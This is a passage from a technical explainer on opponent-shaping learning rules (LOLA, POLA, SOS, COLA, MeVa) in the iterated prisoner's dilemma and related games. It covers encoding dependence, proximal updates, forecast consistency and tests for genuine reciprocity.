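The worked example from the previous section shows how this can undo shaping. There, player 1 cooperated with probability a after cooperation and b after defection, and at the starting point its LOLA gradient was −0.5 + 4η for a and −0.5 − 4η for b. Now let player 1 store a and the difference d = b − a instead. Changing a while holding d fixed moves both probabilities together. That leaves player 1's reciprocity, a − b, unchanged, so it has no effect on what player 2 has an incentive to learn. The shaping term for a is now zero, and its gradient is

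(−0.5 + 4η) + (−0.5 − 4η) = −1.

No value of η can make this positive. With η = 1/4 and δ = 0.1, a and b are 0.30 and 0.01 after two steps, compared with 0.59 and 0.21 in the original encoding. The game, the starting policy and the forecast of player 2 are unchanged, but player 1 now learns to cooperate less after cooperation.

A neural network's weights resemble this second encoding, since most of them affect the agent's behaviour in several situations. Raising the output unit's bias, for instance, makes the agent cooperate more in every situation. To learn tit-for-tat, the network has to cooperate more after the opponent cooperates and less after the opponent defects, but changing a weight tends to move both in the same direction.

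Reordering the units in a layer is a harmless change of encoding. It only shuffles the list of weights, so distances stay the same and a gradient step has the same effect on behaviour. Rescaling the weights can change that effect, even when the network's output stays the same. For example, the common ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the output unchanged, but later gradient steps change the behaviour differently.

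A well-known remedy is the natural gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient so that the size of a step reflects how much the model's output changes. However, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) points out that its path is independent of the encoding only if the steps are infinitely small. It therefore suits LOLA poorly, because LOLA's look-ahead step has to be fairly large for shaping to outweigh the naive gradient.

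### When the co-player's policy is unknown

LOLA's forecast of the co-player depends on the encoding too. When player 1 has to infer the co-player's policy from the co-player's moves, a table and a network can fit those moves equally well and still give different forecasts. Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA "ill-specified" in this setting.

They tested how much this matters in the standard game by varying only how the co-player model was encoded. The agents kept their own policies in ordinary tables, and the model matched the co-player's behaviour perfectly to rule out errors from limited data.

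| LOLA's model of the co-player | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Table with a changed basis | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Changing the basis, this time by tying the other numbers to the one for DD, stopped LOLA from learning to reciprocate, but modelling the co-player as a neural network did no harm. Zhao and colleagues argue that the forecast is usually simple, because a naive co-player moves towards defection in every situation however it encodes its policy, whereas learning to reciprocate requires second derivatives and finer distinctions between situations. So the objection to LOLA is sound in principle, but in this small game the way the agent encoded its own policy mattered more than the way it modelled the co-player.

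### The proximal operator

POLA, short for proximal LOLA, changes how the agent measures the size of a learning step. It builds on the proximal operator, a standard tool in optimization. To improve on a current point v, a gradient method looks at the slope at v and takes a step. A proximal method instead solves a small problem: find the point x that makes the cost f low without being too far from v. Parikh and Boyd (2013), in *Proximal Algorithms*, define it as

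prox(v) = the x that minimises f(x) + (1/2λ)·‖x − v‖²,

where ‖x − v‖ is the Euclidean distance and λ sets how far x may move. A large λ makes distance cheap, so x goes most of the way to the lowest point of f. A small λ keeps x near v.

For f(x) = x² and v = 3, the proximal step gives 3/(1 + 2λ), and a gradient step of size λ gives 3 − 6λ.

| λ | Proximal step goes to | Gradient step goes to |
|---|---|---|
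| 0.01 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −9 |

For small λ, the two methods give nearly the same result. For large λ, the gradient step overshoots the minimum at 0 because it uses the slope at v for the whole step. The proximal step doesn't overshoot because it accounts for the actual shape of f.

A gradient step is a simplified proximal step. If we replace f with its tangent line at v, the exact solution to the proximal problem is v − λ·f′(v), which is the gradient step. Gradient descent therefore approximates f with a straight line and measures distance between parameter values, and POLA changes both the approximation and the distance measure.

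### Ideal POLA

The full version, which Zhao and colleagues call ideal POLA, nests one problem inside another. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' current policies, and let D(p, x) measure how differently policies p and x behave.

**Inner problem.** For each policy x that player 1 might adopt, it predicts that player 2 will switch to the policy y that maximises

V₂(x, y) − β_in · D(p₂, y).

**Outer problem.** Player 1 then adopts the x that maximises

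V₁(x, y(x)) − β_out · D(p₁, x),

where y(x) is the solution to the inner problem.

Player 1 looks for a policy close to its present one that will do well after player 2 has made a limited improvement to its own policy. The shaping comes from y(x), because player 1 takes into account that a different x would make player 2 learn something different. The weights β_in and β_out limit how far each player moves. A small β_in corresponds to a large η in LOLA, since it lets the predicted co-player change a lot in one update. As in LOLA, player 1 assumes that player 2 improves its own return without looking ahead.

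For D, Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over situations. In one situation, if the old probability of cooperating is p and the new one is x, it equals

p·ln(p/x) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − x)).

Changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.02, while changing it from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.51. The formula uses only the probabilities of moves, not the weights, so in the example with a and b, it would make no difference whether player 1 stored b or b − a.

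That observation is essentially the proof of Zhao and colleagues' main theorem, which is that if two pairs of agents start with the same behaviour, they have the same behaviour after a POLA update, whatever their weights. Each player's return and penalty depend only on how the two policies behave. Two encodings of p₂ therefore give the same inner problem and the same prediction y(x). The outer problem is then also the same for both encodings of p₁, so the solutions behave identically, even if their weights differ.

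The theorem assumes that each problem has a single best solution. Parikh and Boyd guarantee this for the ordinary proximal operator by restricting f to convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. Returns in the IPD don't have such a simple shape. In a neural network, many sets of weights also produce the same policy, so the best weights are never unique. These ties are harmless because the tied solutions behave alike, but a tie between policies that behave differently would break the guarantee, and nothing in the IPD rules that out. The theorem ensures only that what POLA learns from a given starting policy doesn't depend on the encoding, not that POLA learns to cooperate.

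Three simplifications turn POLA into LOLA. The first measures distance between weights instead of behaviours, which makes LOLA sensitive to the encoding. The second replaces player 2's return with its linear approximation, which turns the inner problem into a naive gradient step. The third does the same with player 1's return after that step, which turns the outer problem into a gradient step too. The result is the direct version of LOLA, which skips the original Taylor expansion.

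### Two practical versions

Solving the nested problems exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues built two approximations.

Outer POLA is for games like the memory-one IPD, where the agent can calculate returns exactly. It forecasts player 2's update with LOLA's naive gradient step and treats only player 1's update as a proximal problem. Player 1 makes a trial copy of its policy, computes how player 2 would respond to it, and adjusts the copy to raise its return minus the penalty. It repeats this until the copy stops changing, then adopts it. The penalty weights all five situations equally. Outer POLA is still sensitive to player 2's encoding because the forecast is an ordinary gradient step.

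POLA-DiCE is for games where agents have to estimate returns from play, and it uses the DiCE estimator to differentiate through simulated learning. One update for player 1 works like this:

1. Make a trial copy of player 1's policy.
2. Make a fresh copy of player 2's current policy. Play a batch of games between the copies and improve player 2's copy by one gradient step on its penalised return. Repeat for a set number of inner steps.
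3. Play a new batch against the improved copy of player 2. Adjust player 1's trial copy by one gradient step on its own penalised return, differentiating through all the inner steps. This is one outer step.
4. Go back to step 2, keeping player 1's trial copy but resetting player 2's. After the last outer step, player 1 adopts its trial copy.

With one outer step and no penalties, this is exactly LOLA-DiCE. The outer penalty has no effect in the first outer step. The trial copy is still identical to the current policy, so the divergence between them and its slope are both zero. The penalty matters only once the trial copy has moved, which is why POLA needs many outer steps.

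The same is true of the inner penalty. In the main experiments with sampled games, Zhao and colleagues used 200 outer steps but only two inner steps, so the inner penalty affected only one of the two inner steps. The predicted co-player was therefore close to one that takes two ordinary gradient steps. As they ran it, POLA-DiCE comes much closer to the ideal in updating the agent's own policy than in predicting the co-player's.

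### Results in the one-step game

Zhao and colleagues wrote the prisoner's dilemma with a single parameter, the cooperation factor f, to vary how hard cooperation is to learn. Each player receives f/2 for every player who cooperates, including itself, and loses 1 if it cooperates. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises the other player's by f/2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. Cooperation is harder to learn at lower values of f, because a cooperator loses more and the other player gains less.

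At f = 4/3, each player gets 1/3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1/3 and the defector gets 2/3. Multiplying these payoffs by 3 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used for LOLA.

The next table shows the probabilities of cooperating that agents learned at f = 1.33, averaged over both agents in 20 runs.

| Rule | Encoding | Start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
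|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA | Changed basis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA | Table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA | Neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA | Changed basis | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

Changing only the encoding can change what LOLA agents learn from perfect tit-for-tat to near-constant defection. With outer POLA, agents cooperate after mutual cooperation in all three encodings, and they cooperate more after the co-player cooperates than after it defects.

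Outer POLA isn't better everywhere, though. With an ordinary table, LOLA's agents are closer to tit-for-tat. The POLA networks are also rather lenient, since they cooperate 45% of the time right after the co-player exploits them. They open with defection about a third of the time, and after mutual defection they almost never try to cooperate again. These policies may not be final, because the outer POLA networks took only two full updates. The LOLA networks took 100, but each was a single gradient step. The paper's public code on GitHub, Silent-Zebra's *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, lists the settings for these runs.

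The gap between the two rules is widest in the harder games. This table compares neural network agents only.

| f | Co-player's gain per point given up | LOLA: CC | LOLA: CD | Outer POLA: CC | Outer POLA: CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1.33 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
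| 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

So LOLA can work with a neural network if players give up little enough by cooperating. At f = 1.4 and above, its networks mostly learned to keep cooperation going. At 1.25 and below, Silent-Zebra could not find any settings with which a LOLA network reached tit-for-tat even once in 20 runs, though Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds for counting a run as tit-for-tat somewhat arbitrary. They picked the best settings they could find for each case, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain LOLA's failures.

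Outer POLA had trouble in one case, the changed basis at f = 1.1. Its agents still cooperated 87% of the time after mutual cooperation, but only 29% of the time after DC, where tit-for-tat always cooperates. The practical version is only roughly independent of the encoding, as this case shows.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the test with three different models of the co-player, using a version of POLA with one outer step and 100 to 200 inner steps. The agents learned to reciprocate under all three. With the changed basis, with which LOLA had failed, they cooperated with probability 1.00 after mutual cooperation and 0.02 after CD. The results still differed slightly across models, even with that many inner steps.

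### Longer memory and the Coin Game

A table can't represent an agent that remembers every earlier round, because there are too many possible histories. For this version of the IPD, Zhao and colleagues used a recurrent network with 64 hidden units. Agents played 50 rounds per game at f = 1.33, and every estimate used a batch of 2,000 games.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, LOLA-DiCE agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect. POLA-DiCE agents almost always cooperated with each other and scored close to the maximum. POLA-DiCE did about as well when its agents had to model the co-player from its moves.

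High scores between trained partners could also come from unconditional cooperation, so Zhao and colleagues matched the agents with a fixed program that always defects. The best possible score against it is 0, which a player gets by defecting too. POLA agents defected with high probability and scored close to 0, which rules out unconditional cooperation. This is the easiest test of its kind, and Aghajohari and colleagues later used a harder one, with a co-player that searches for ways to exploit the agent.

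The results in the Coin Game were similar. In Zhao and colleagues' version, coins alternate between red and blue, and each agent can earn at most a third of a point per step if both cooperate. Over ten seeds, POLA-DiCE agents mostly left each other's coins alone and came close to that maximum. Against a program that always took the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour, POLA-DiCE agents competed for the coins and scored near 0. LOLA-DiCE agents quickly learned to defect, and their training then became very unstable.

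POLA agents that had to model the co-player cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game, probably because the model added noise. After publication, Silent-Zebra fixed bugs in the code and reran the experiments. The main POLA results stayed about the same, the version with a co-player model improved, and LOLA-DiCE was unaffected. Because the original LOLA paper's Coin Game result cannot be reproduced, the POLA results are better evidence that look-ahead learning can produce reciprocity with neural networks in a game where cooperation takes many moves.

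The comparison with LOLA was also reasonably fair. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates for LOLA-DiCE in each game and found none that worked reliably, while they did little tuning of POLA-DiCE in the IPD. In the IPD with full memory, both methods took about 20,000 steps under Silent-Zebra's settings, LOLA in updates of one step each and POLA in about 100 updates of 200 steps each. POLA used about 1.5 times as much play, because it needs three batches of games per outer step where LOLA needs two, but Zhao and colleagues say that allowing for this would not change their conclusions.

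POLA's better results in these larger games are less clearly due to its lower dependence on the encoding. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the encoding directly only in the one-step IPD, where they could compare networks with identical behaviour. Unlike LOLA-DiCE, POLA-DiCE also takes 200 steps against the same starting version of the co-player before either agent's policy changes, and the penalty limits how far it moves during those steps. Either difference could make training steadier whatever the encoding. Zhao and colleagues describe the encoding as one factor that makes LOLA hard to scale, and these experiments don't support a stronger claim.

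### What POLA costs

With 200 outer steps, three batches per step and 2,000 games per batch, an update for one agent takes 1.2 million simulated games. One run took about 24 hours on one GPU in the Coin Game and 8 to 10 hours in the IPD with full memory. Most experiments in the one-step IPD took minutes on free online processors. The 3 by 3 Coin Game is tiny, so the amount of computation is a serious obstacle to using POLA in anything larger.

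Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the number of new games needed by letting agents reuse a batch for several steps. When they did this for the outer steps, agents learned to reciprocate much less consistently. More inner steps would bring the forecast closer to the ideal, but the software has to keep every inner step in memory to differentiate through it. That leaves room for fewer games per batch, which makes the gradients noisier. In the Coin Game with a co-player model, using more than four inner steps did not help, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the smaller batches were the reason.

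POLA also adds settings that LOLA doesn't have, namely two penalty weights and the number of outer steps. Changing the outer weight seems to have little effect, since values of 30, 100 and 200 gave similar results in the IPD with full memory. Results depended more on the inner weight and the inner step size, which together determine how much learning the agent expects from its co-player.

Finally, simulating games requires a model of the environment. In all these experiments, the agents knew exactly how the game worked and could simulate as many games as they needed. Zhao and colleagues note that an agent could learn a model instead, but they did not test this. Modelling the co-player also takes many real games. Between updates, each agent observed 200 batches of 2,000 games, or 400,000 in all, to learn how the other one played.

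## What goes wrong when both players assume the other is naive?

When two LOLA agents play each other, each assumes the other will take a naive learning step. This assumption is wrong because the other's step also includes a shaping term. Willi and colleagues call LOLA inconsistent for this reason.

LOLA also gets the timing wrong in two ways. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that each agent models only the co-player's update and treats its own policy as fixed. Letcher and colleagues add that the agent treats the co-player's step as a response to the policy it is about to adopt. But both agents update simultaneously, so the co-player can only respond to that policy one step later.

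Pairs of LOLA agents cooperate in the IPD even though each wrongly assumes the other is naive. But Letcher and colleagues built a simple game in which two LOLA agents leave a good outcome and both end up worse off.

### Stable fixed points

Letcher and colleagues describe games in terms of losses, which each player tries to minimize. A fixed point is a pair of policies at which each player's own gradient is zero, so two naive learners would stay there.

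Some fixed points are worse for both players than points nearby. Suppose player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and both have the loss xy. At x = y = 0, neither player can gain by moving alone. But if one player increases their variable and the other decreases theirs, both losses fall, and they keep falling the further the players move.

This cannot happen at a stable fixed point, where the players' gradient steps do not carry them further away after any small displacement v. Formally, let H be the matrix of derivatives of each player's gradient with respect to each player's parameters. The point is stable if vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every v. In the example, v = (1, −1) gives vᵀHv = −2, so the origin is not stable.

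Letcher and colleagues treat stable fixed points as the closest thing a game has to the minimum of a single function, and they want a learning rule that reaches a stable fixed point to stay there.

### The tandem game

Two riders sit on a tandem, facing opposite ways. They push with forces x and y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bike moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

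L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Each rider's own gradient is 2(s − 1), where s = x + y, so every pair with s = 1 is a fixed point. All of these points are stable because vᵀHv = 2(v₁ + v₂)² is never negative. At each fixed point, the two losses are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which average zero.

Letcher and colleagues use one number, α, both for the agents' own step size and for the step they expect from the co-player. With all three terms, a LOLA rider's gradient is

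2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

The three terms are, in order, the naive gradient, the adjustment term and the shaping term. At s = 1, the first two are zero but the shaping term is −4α. The riders move against the gradient, so both start to pedal harder.

This would be a good plan with a naive partner. For each extra unit the LOLA rider pushes, a naive rider eases off by 2α, which lowers the LOLA rider's loss. With α = 0.1, the LOLA rider eventually adds 0.025 to its force at every step, while the naive rider reduces its force by the same amount. The LOLA rider's loss then falls without limit.

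When both riders use LOLA, both push and neither gives way as expected. They come to rest at

s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

With α = 0.1, s = 4/3 and the average loss is s² − s = 4/9. LOLA's average loss over 300 training runs matched this calculated value. The two riders' gradients are always equal, so the difference between x and y never changes. Each rider therefore ends up 4/9 worse off than if both had started from the same point and learned naively. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

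The paper also says that LOLA can only reach these worse outcomes, whatever the value of α, but this is true only when α is below 1/4. When α is 1/4 or more, the riders push harder and harder and never settle.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

LookAhead, which drops LOLA's shaping term, stays at every stable fixed point of the tandem game because both of its terms contain the factor s − 1. But it mostly defects in the IPD. Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) to combine LookAhead's stability with LOLA's cooperation.

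SOS keeps all three terms and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. SOS is the same as LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. At every step, the agents set p to the smaller of two limits.

One limit on p depends on whether the shaping term points broadly the same way as the LookAhead step. If it does, p can be 1. If it points against that step, p has to be small enough that shaping cancels at most a set fraction of it, such as half. In the tandem game, LOLA riders come to rest at s = 4/3 because the LookAhead part of the gradient, 0.53, and the shaping term, −0.53, cancel. SOS halves the shaping term there, so the riders ease off towards s = 1.

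The other limit applies near fixed points. When the length of the players' combined naive gradient is below a threshold, p is at most the square of that length, so shaping fades out as the gradient approaches zero.

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about SOS for small enough step sizes. If SOS starts close enough to a stable fixed point, it converges to that point. If it converges at all, it converges to a fixed point. From a random start near a saddle like the origin of the xy game, it has zero probability of converging to that saddle. These results don't guarantee that SOS converges from a distant start, or that the fixed point it reaches is a good one.

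The convergence theorem also requires H to be invertible, which it isn't in the tandem game, where the stable points form a line. The evidence for that game is experimental, with SOS reaching an average loss of zero over 300 runs.

In the IPD, SOS learned almost the same policies as LOLA. But Letcher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold for the second limit low, at 0.1, because a rule that preserves every stable fixed point can settle at poor ones.

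The Logistic Game, which Cooijmans and colleagues used as a test, shows the same problem clearly. It has two stable fixed points and both players prefer the same one, but naive learners go to whichever is nearer. Failing to preserve stable fixed points is therefore not always a defect, because both players would gain by moving from the worse point to the better one.

### Making the two forecasts agree

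SOS limits the damage but leaves the forecast alone, so each agent still expects a naive co-player. A direct way to correct the forecast is higher-order LOLA. Writing hⁿ for the learning step of an agent of order n, the series is

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ), and likewise for player 2.

Order 0 is naive learning, order 1 is LOLA, and an agent of any higher order assumes its co-player is one order below it. Two agents of the same finite order are therefore wrong about each other. Willi and colleagues prove that if the series and its gradients converge, this error disappears in the limit, because each agent then correctly predicts the other's step.

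The series doesn't always converge. In the tandem game with α = 1, the step of order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s). When the riders are at s = 1, the step is 0 for a naive learner, 4 for LOLA, 12 for a second-order learner and 28 for a third-order learner. At each higher order, a learner expects its partner to push harder and pushes harder itself. Each higher order also needs one more level of derivatives.

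Willi and colleagues therefore developed COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, which looks for the end of the series without computing the series. It uses two small neural networks, f₁ and f₂. Each takes both players' policies as input and outputs one player's learning step. The steps are consistent if

f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) and f₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

for every pair of policies. Training draws random pairs of policies and adjusts the networks to shrink the gap between the two sides of these equations. The players then learn the game with the networks' outputs in place of their usual gradient steps. COLA needs only second derivatives, like LOLA.

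COLA closes the gap well in the tandem game. With α = 1, the squared gap is 128 for LOLA and 131,072 for sixth-order LOLA, but practically zero for COLA. With α = 0.1, raising LOLA's order also works, and the gap falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at sixth order.

### Was the false belief to blame?

According to Willi and colleagues, the idea that inconsistency causes LOLA's failure comes from Letcher's master's thesis, *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (2018). If the idea were right, consistent agents would stay at the stable fixed points of the tandem game.

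With α = 1, Willi and colleagues give two consistent pairs of steps for this game. Both riders change their force by −2(s + 1) in one pair and by −(s − 2)/2 in the other. At s = 1 these changes equal −4 and 1/2, so the riders leave the fixed point either way. They also prove that, for any α, no consistent pair of linear steps can preserve more than one of the game's infinitely many stable points. The proof doesn't rule out nonlinear steps that do, but the COLA networks, which are not restricted to linear steps, also missed the stable points in experiments.

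Correcting the belief reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. In the general version of the second pair, the one that converges, the riders settle at s = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2, with an average loss of exactly 2α. With α = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, about half that of LOLA riders. Some loss remains because a consistent partner still gives way by about 0.15 for each unit of push, compared with 0.2 for a naive partner, so each rider still gains by pushing and both push too hard.

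LookAhead agents also expect a naive co-player, yet they stay at the fixed points. This is further evidence that the shaping term causes the failure, whether or not the agents' beliefs are correct. Cooijmans and colleagues' method, Meta-Value Learning (MeVa), also corrects what each agent assumes about its own learning, but it still fails to preserve the original game's equilibria. Willi's doctoral thesis, *Intelligent Interaction at Scale* (2026), leaves open what would make shaping stable.

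### Where consistency helps

Consistency helps most when the look-ahead rate is high. The next table compares LOLA and COLA under those conditions.

| Game | LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem | Diverges | Settles, but not at a stable fixed point |
| Hamiltonian game (losses xy and −xy) | Diverges for α above 1 | Reaches the equilibrium |
| Matching pennies | Mostly fails to converge | Converges |
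| Ultimatum game | Does not reliably reach the fair split | Reliably reaches it |
| Chicken | Swerves only in the direct version | Swerves |
| IPD | Tit-for-tat | Near-best total score, with a noisier policy |

Willi and colleagues prove that, in the Hamiltonian game, a consistent pair of linear steps converges at every look-ahead rate, and converges faster at higher rates. SOS diverges in this game under the same conditions as LOLA.

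In the Ultimatum game, which Willi and colleagues took from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), player 1 offers to split $10 either evenly or 8 to 2 in its own favour. If player 2 rejects the uneven offer, both get nothing. COLA was the only method that reliably ended at the even split. But at a low look-ahead rate, every method ended at the uneven one, so consistency alone doesn't make agents fair.

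### Does cooperation in the IPD depend on the mistake?

Evidence from small experiments suggests that LOLA's cooperation in the IPD does not depend on each agent wrongly assuming that the other is naive.

With a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA pairs came close to the best possible total score. Willi and colleagues describe the pairs' policies as similar to tit-for-tat but noisier, yet write elsewhere that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. There is therefore clearer evidence that the pairs cooperated than that they reciprocated.

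COLA's forecasts were also only partly correct in this game. Its consistency gap was 1.06, far below fourth-order LOLA's 381 but far above its own near-zero gap in the tandem game. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, where every method defects, COLA was less consistent than LOLA even though it was designed for consistency, with a gap of 0.16 against LOLA's 0.002. Higher-order LOLA defected at that rate despite almost perfect forecasts.

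MeVa gives stronger evidence. A MeVa agent judges a pair of policies by its own returns over all future learning steps, with later steps counting less, and it assumes that both agents will learn in this same way. Writing f for the players' returns at the joint policy x, and γ for the discount on later learning steps, the value it tries to raise is

V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), where x′ is the pair of policies after both agents take their next step.

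A neural network learns to estimate V, and each agent follows the gradient of its own estimate. When two MeVa agents meet, each is roughly right about how both will learn. In the five-number IPD they scored −1.05 each, and two LOLA agents scored −1.04. MeVa doesn't cooperate unconditionally, since a naive learner paired with it scored only −2.00. The comparison shows that agents without LOLA's mistake can cooperate about as well, but it can't isolate the effect of the corrected belief because MeVa also looks many learning steps ahead.

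The second-order test in the original LOLA paper supports the same conclusion. One agent correctly expected a LOLA co-player, and the pair still scored fairly close to full cooperation.

Better forecasts without shaping do not produce cooperation. Competitive gradient descent, a method from 2019, defects in the IPD even at a high look-ahead rate. It was supposed to give the limit of higher-order LOLA in a single formula, but Willi and colleagues prove that it gives the limit of higher-order LookAhead instead.

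The mistake probably matters so little in the IPD because a LOLA co-player's update still includes the naive gradient, so the co-player does respond when reciprocity makes cooperation worthwhile. When both players become more reciprocal, they give each other a reason to cooperate, unlike the two riders, who get in each other's way when both push harder.

POLA agents make the same mistake, since they also assume that their co-player won't try to shape them. COLA corrects this, but its updates, unlike POLA's, depend on how the agents encode their policies, because it defines consistency through ordinary gradients. Zhao and colleagues note both limitations and leave to future work versions of COLA and SOS that don't depend on the encoding. The COLA experiments cover only games with a handful of parameters, and Willi identifies the computation needed for second derivatives as a major obstacle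 to using COLA with large neural networks.

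## How can real reciprocity be told from its appearance?

Two agents that each score −1 in the IPD must be cooperating, but the score can't show what either would do if the other defected. They could be playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. To find out, researchers have to match the agents with other co-players. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Self-play: do two copies, or two agents trained together, earn close to the most they could earn jointly?
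2. Fixed defector: does the agent stop cooperating with a program that always defects?
3. Best response: does the co-player that earns the most against the agent cooperate with it?
4. Cross-play: does the agent cooperate with agents from separate training runs?

The next table shows how five simple policies perform on the tests, with the payoffs and discount factor from the LOLA experiments. Tit-for-tat stands in for the separately trained partner.

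| Policy | Score with a copy | Score against a fixed defector | Co-player's best response | Score with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1 | −3 | Always defect | −1 |
| Always defect | −2 | −2 | Always defect | −1.92 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | −2.04 | Always cooperate | −1 |
| Tit-for-tat, but opens with defection | −2 | −2 | Always cooperate | −1.47 |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgives 60% of defections | −1 | −2.62 | Always defect | −1 |

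An agent that always cooperates gets a perfect score on the self-play test, and one that always defects does as well as possible against a fixed defector. Both fail the best-response test, because a selfish co-player would defect against either.

Some policies pass the best-response test and still don't produce cooperation. If tit-for-tat opens with defection, a co-player does best to accept the first defection and cooperate from then on. But two copies of this policy repeat each other's defections forever. Aghajohari and colleagues got such agents when they trained without self-play. The best-response test also doesn't measure how the players split the gains.

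Cross-play exposes agents that cooperate only by private convention. An agent could open with an odd sequence of moves, play tit-for-tat with anyone who opens the same way, and defect against everyone else. It would do well in self-play, defect against a fixed defector, and give a co-player who knew the sequence good reason to cooperate, but it would fail to cooperate with almost any unfamiliar co-player. However, failing in cross-play doesn't prove that an agent can't reciprocate. Tit-for-tat and the version that opens with defection both copy their co-player's last move, so when paired they take turns defecting and average about −1.5.

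Aghajohari and colleagues test each agent in the Coin Game against a fairly complete set of co-players: a copy of itself, a program that always defects, a program that always cooperates, and a tree search. The tree search plays out many possible continuations against the agent before each move, so it approximates a best response. The cooperating program is useful because reciprocity means cooperating if *and* only if the other player does, and playing against a defector tests only whether the agent withholds cooperation when the other player defects.

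### What the LOLA and POLA papers measured

Foerster and colleagues relied mostly on returns in self-play, but also reported a percentage for tit-for-tat. The paper doesn't define this percentage. It may be the share of the five situations in which *both* agents do what tit-for-tat would do, which would explain why naive learners scored about 20% while earning only −1.98. Two agents that always defect match tit-for-tat in only one of the five situations, after mutual defection, because in the other four tit-for-tat would have at least one of them cooperate.

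By the same count, two unconditional cooperators would match tit-for-tat in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, which gives a score of 40%. If the guess is right, unconditional cooperation alone could not produce LOLA's 81%, and that score is decent evidence that the agents would retaliate.

The Coin Game measure was weaker. Foerster and colleagues reported the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour. An unconditional cooperator would score 100%, and so would an agent that picked up one coin of its own colour and then stood still. Both papers also reported the agents' points, which would reveal the idle agent, but only Zhao and colleagues added a fixed defector as an opponent, which rules out unconditional cooperation.

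In the one-step IPD, Zhao and colleagues counted a run as having found tit-for-tat if the agents' average reward exceeded 80% of the reward for full cooperation and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the co-player defected. At f = 4/3, where f is the cooperation factor, the reward condition corresponds to a score of −1.2 in LOLA's payoffs. The first condition rules out constant defectors and the second rules out unconditional cooperators, so together they are a much better test of reciprocity than a self-play score. However, Zhao and colleagues used the 0.65 threshold for every value of f, even though how much an agent can safely forgive depends heavily on f.

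### How much forgiveness is safe?

Suppose an agent always cooperates after its co-player cooperates, and cooperates with probability x after its co-player defects. Strict tit-for-tat is the case where x = 0. In Zhao and colleagues' game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises the co-player's by f/2.

Now let the co-player alternate between defecting and cooperating. When it defects, the agent is responding to an earlier cooperation and so cooperates, and the co-player gets f/2. When it cooperates, the agent is responding to a defection and cooperates only with probability x, so the co-player gets x·f/2 − (1 − f/2) on average. Over the two rounds that adds up to

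f − 1 + x·f/2.

Two rounds of full cooperation would have given the co-player 2(f − 1). Ignoring discounting, alternating therefore pays better if

x > 2(f − 1)/f.

The limit is 0.5 at f = 4/3 but only 0.18 at f = 1.1. A discount factor of 0.96 lowers these limits to 0.48 and 0.15, because the punishment arrives one round after the gain.

A co-player might try something cleverer than alternating, but against this agent the limit stays the same. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) discusses a result called Akin's lemma, which restricts how a game can go in the long run when one player uses a memory-one policy and the other does anything at all. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction r of rounds, the agent must cooperate in a fraction r + (1 − r)x, whatever the order of the moves. The co-player's average payoff is then

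x·f/2 + r·(f − 1 − x·f/2).

This is a straight line in r. Below the limit it slopes upward, so the co-player does best by always cooperating. Above the limit it slopes downward, so the co-player does best by always defecting. Alternating there gets the co-player half of the possible gain.

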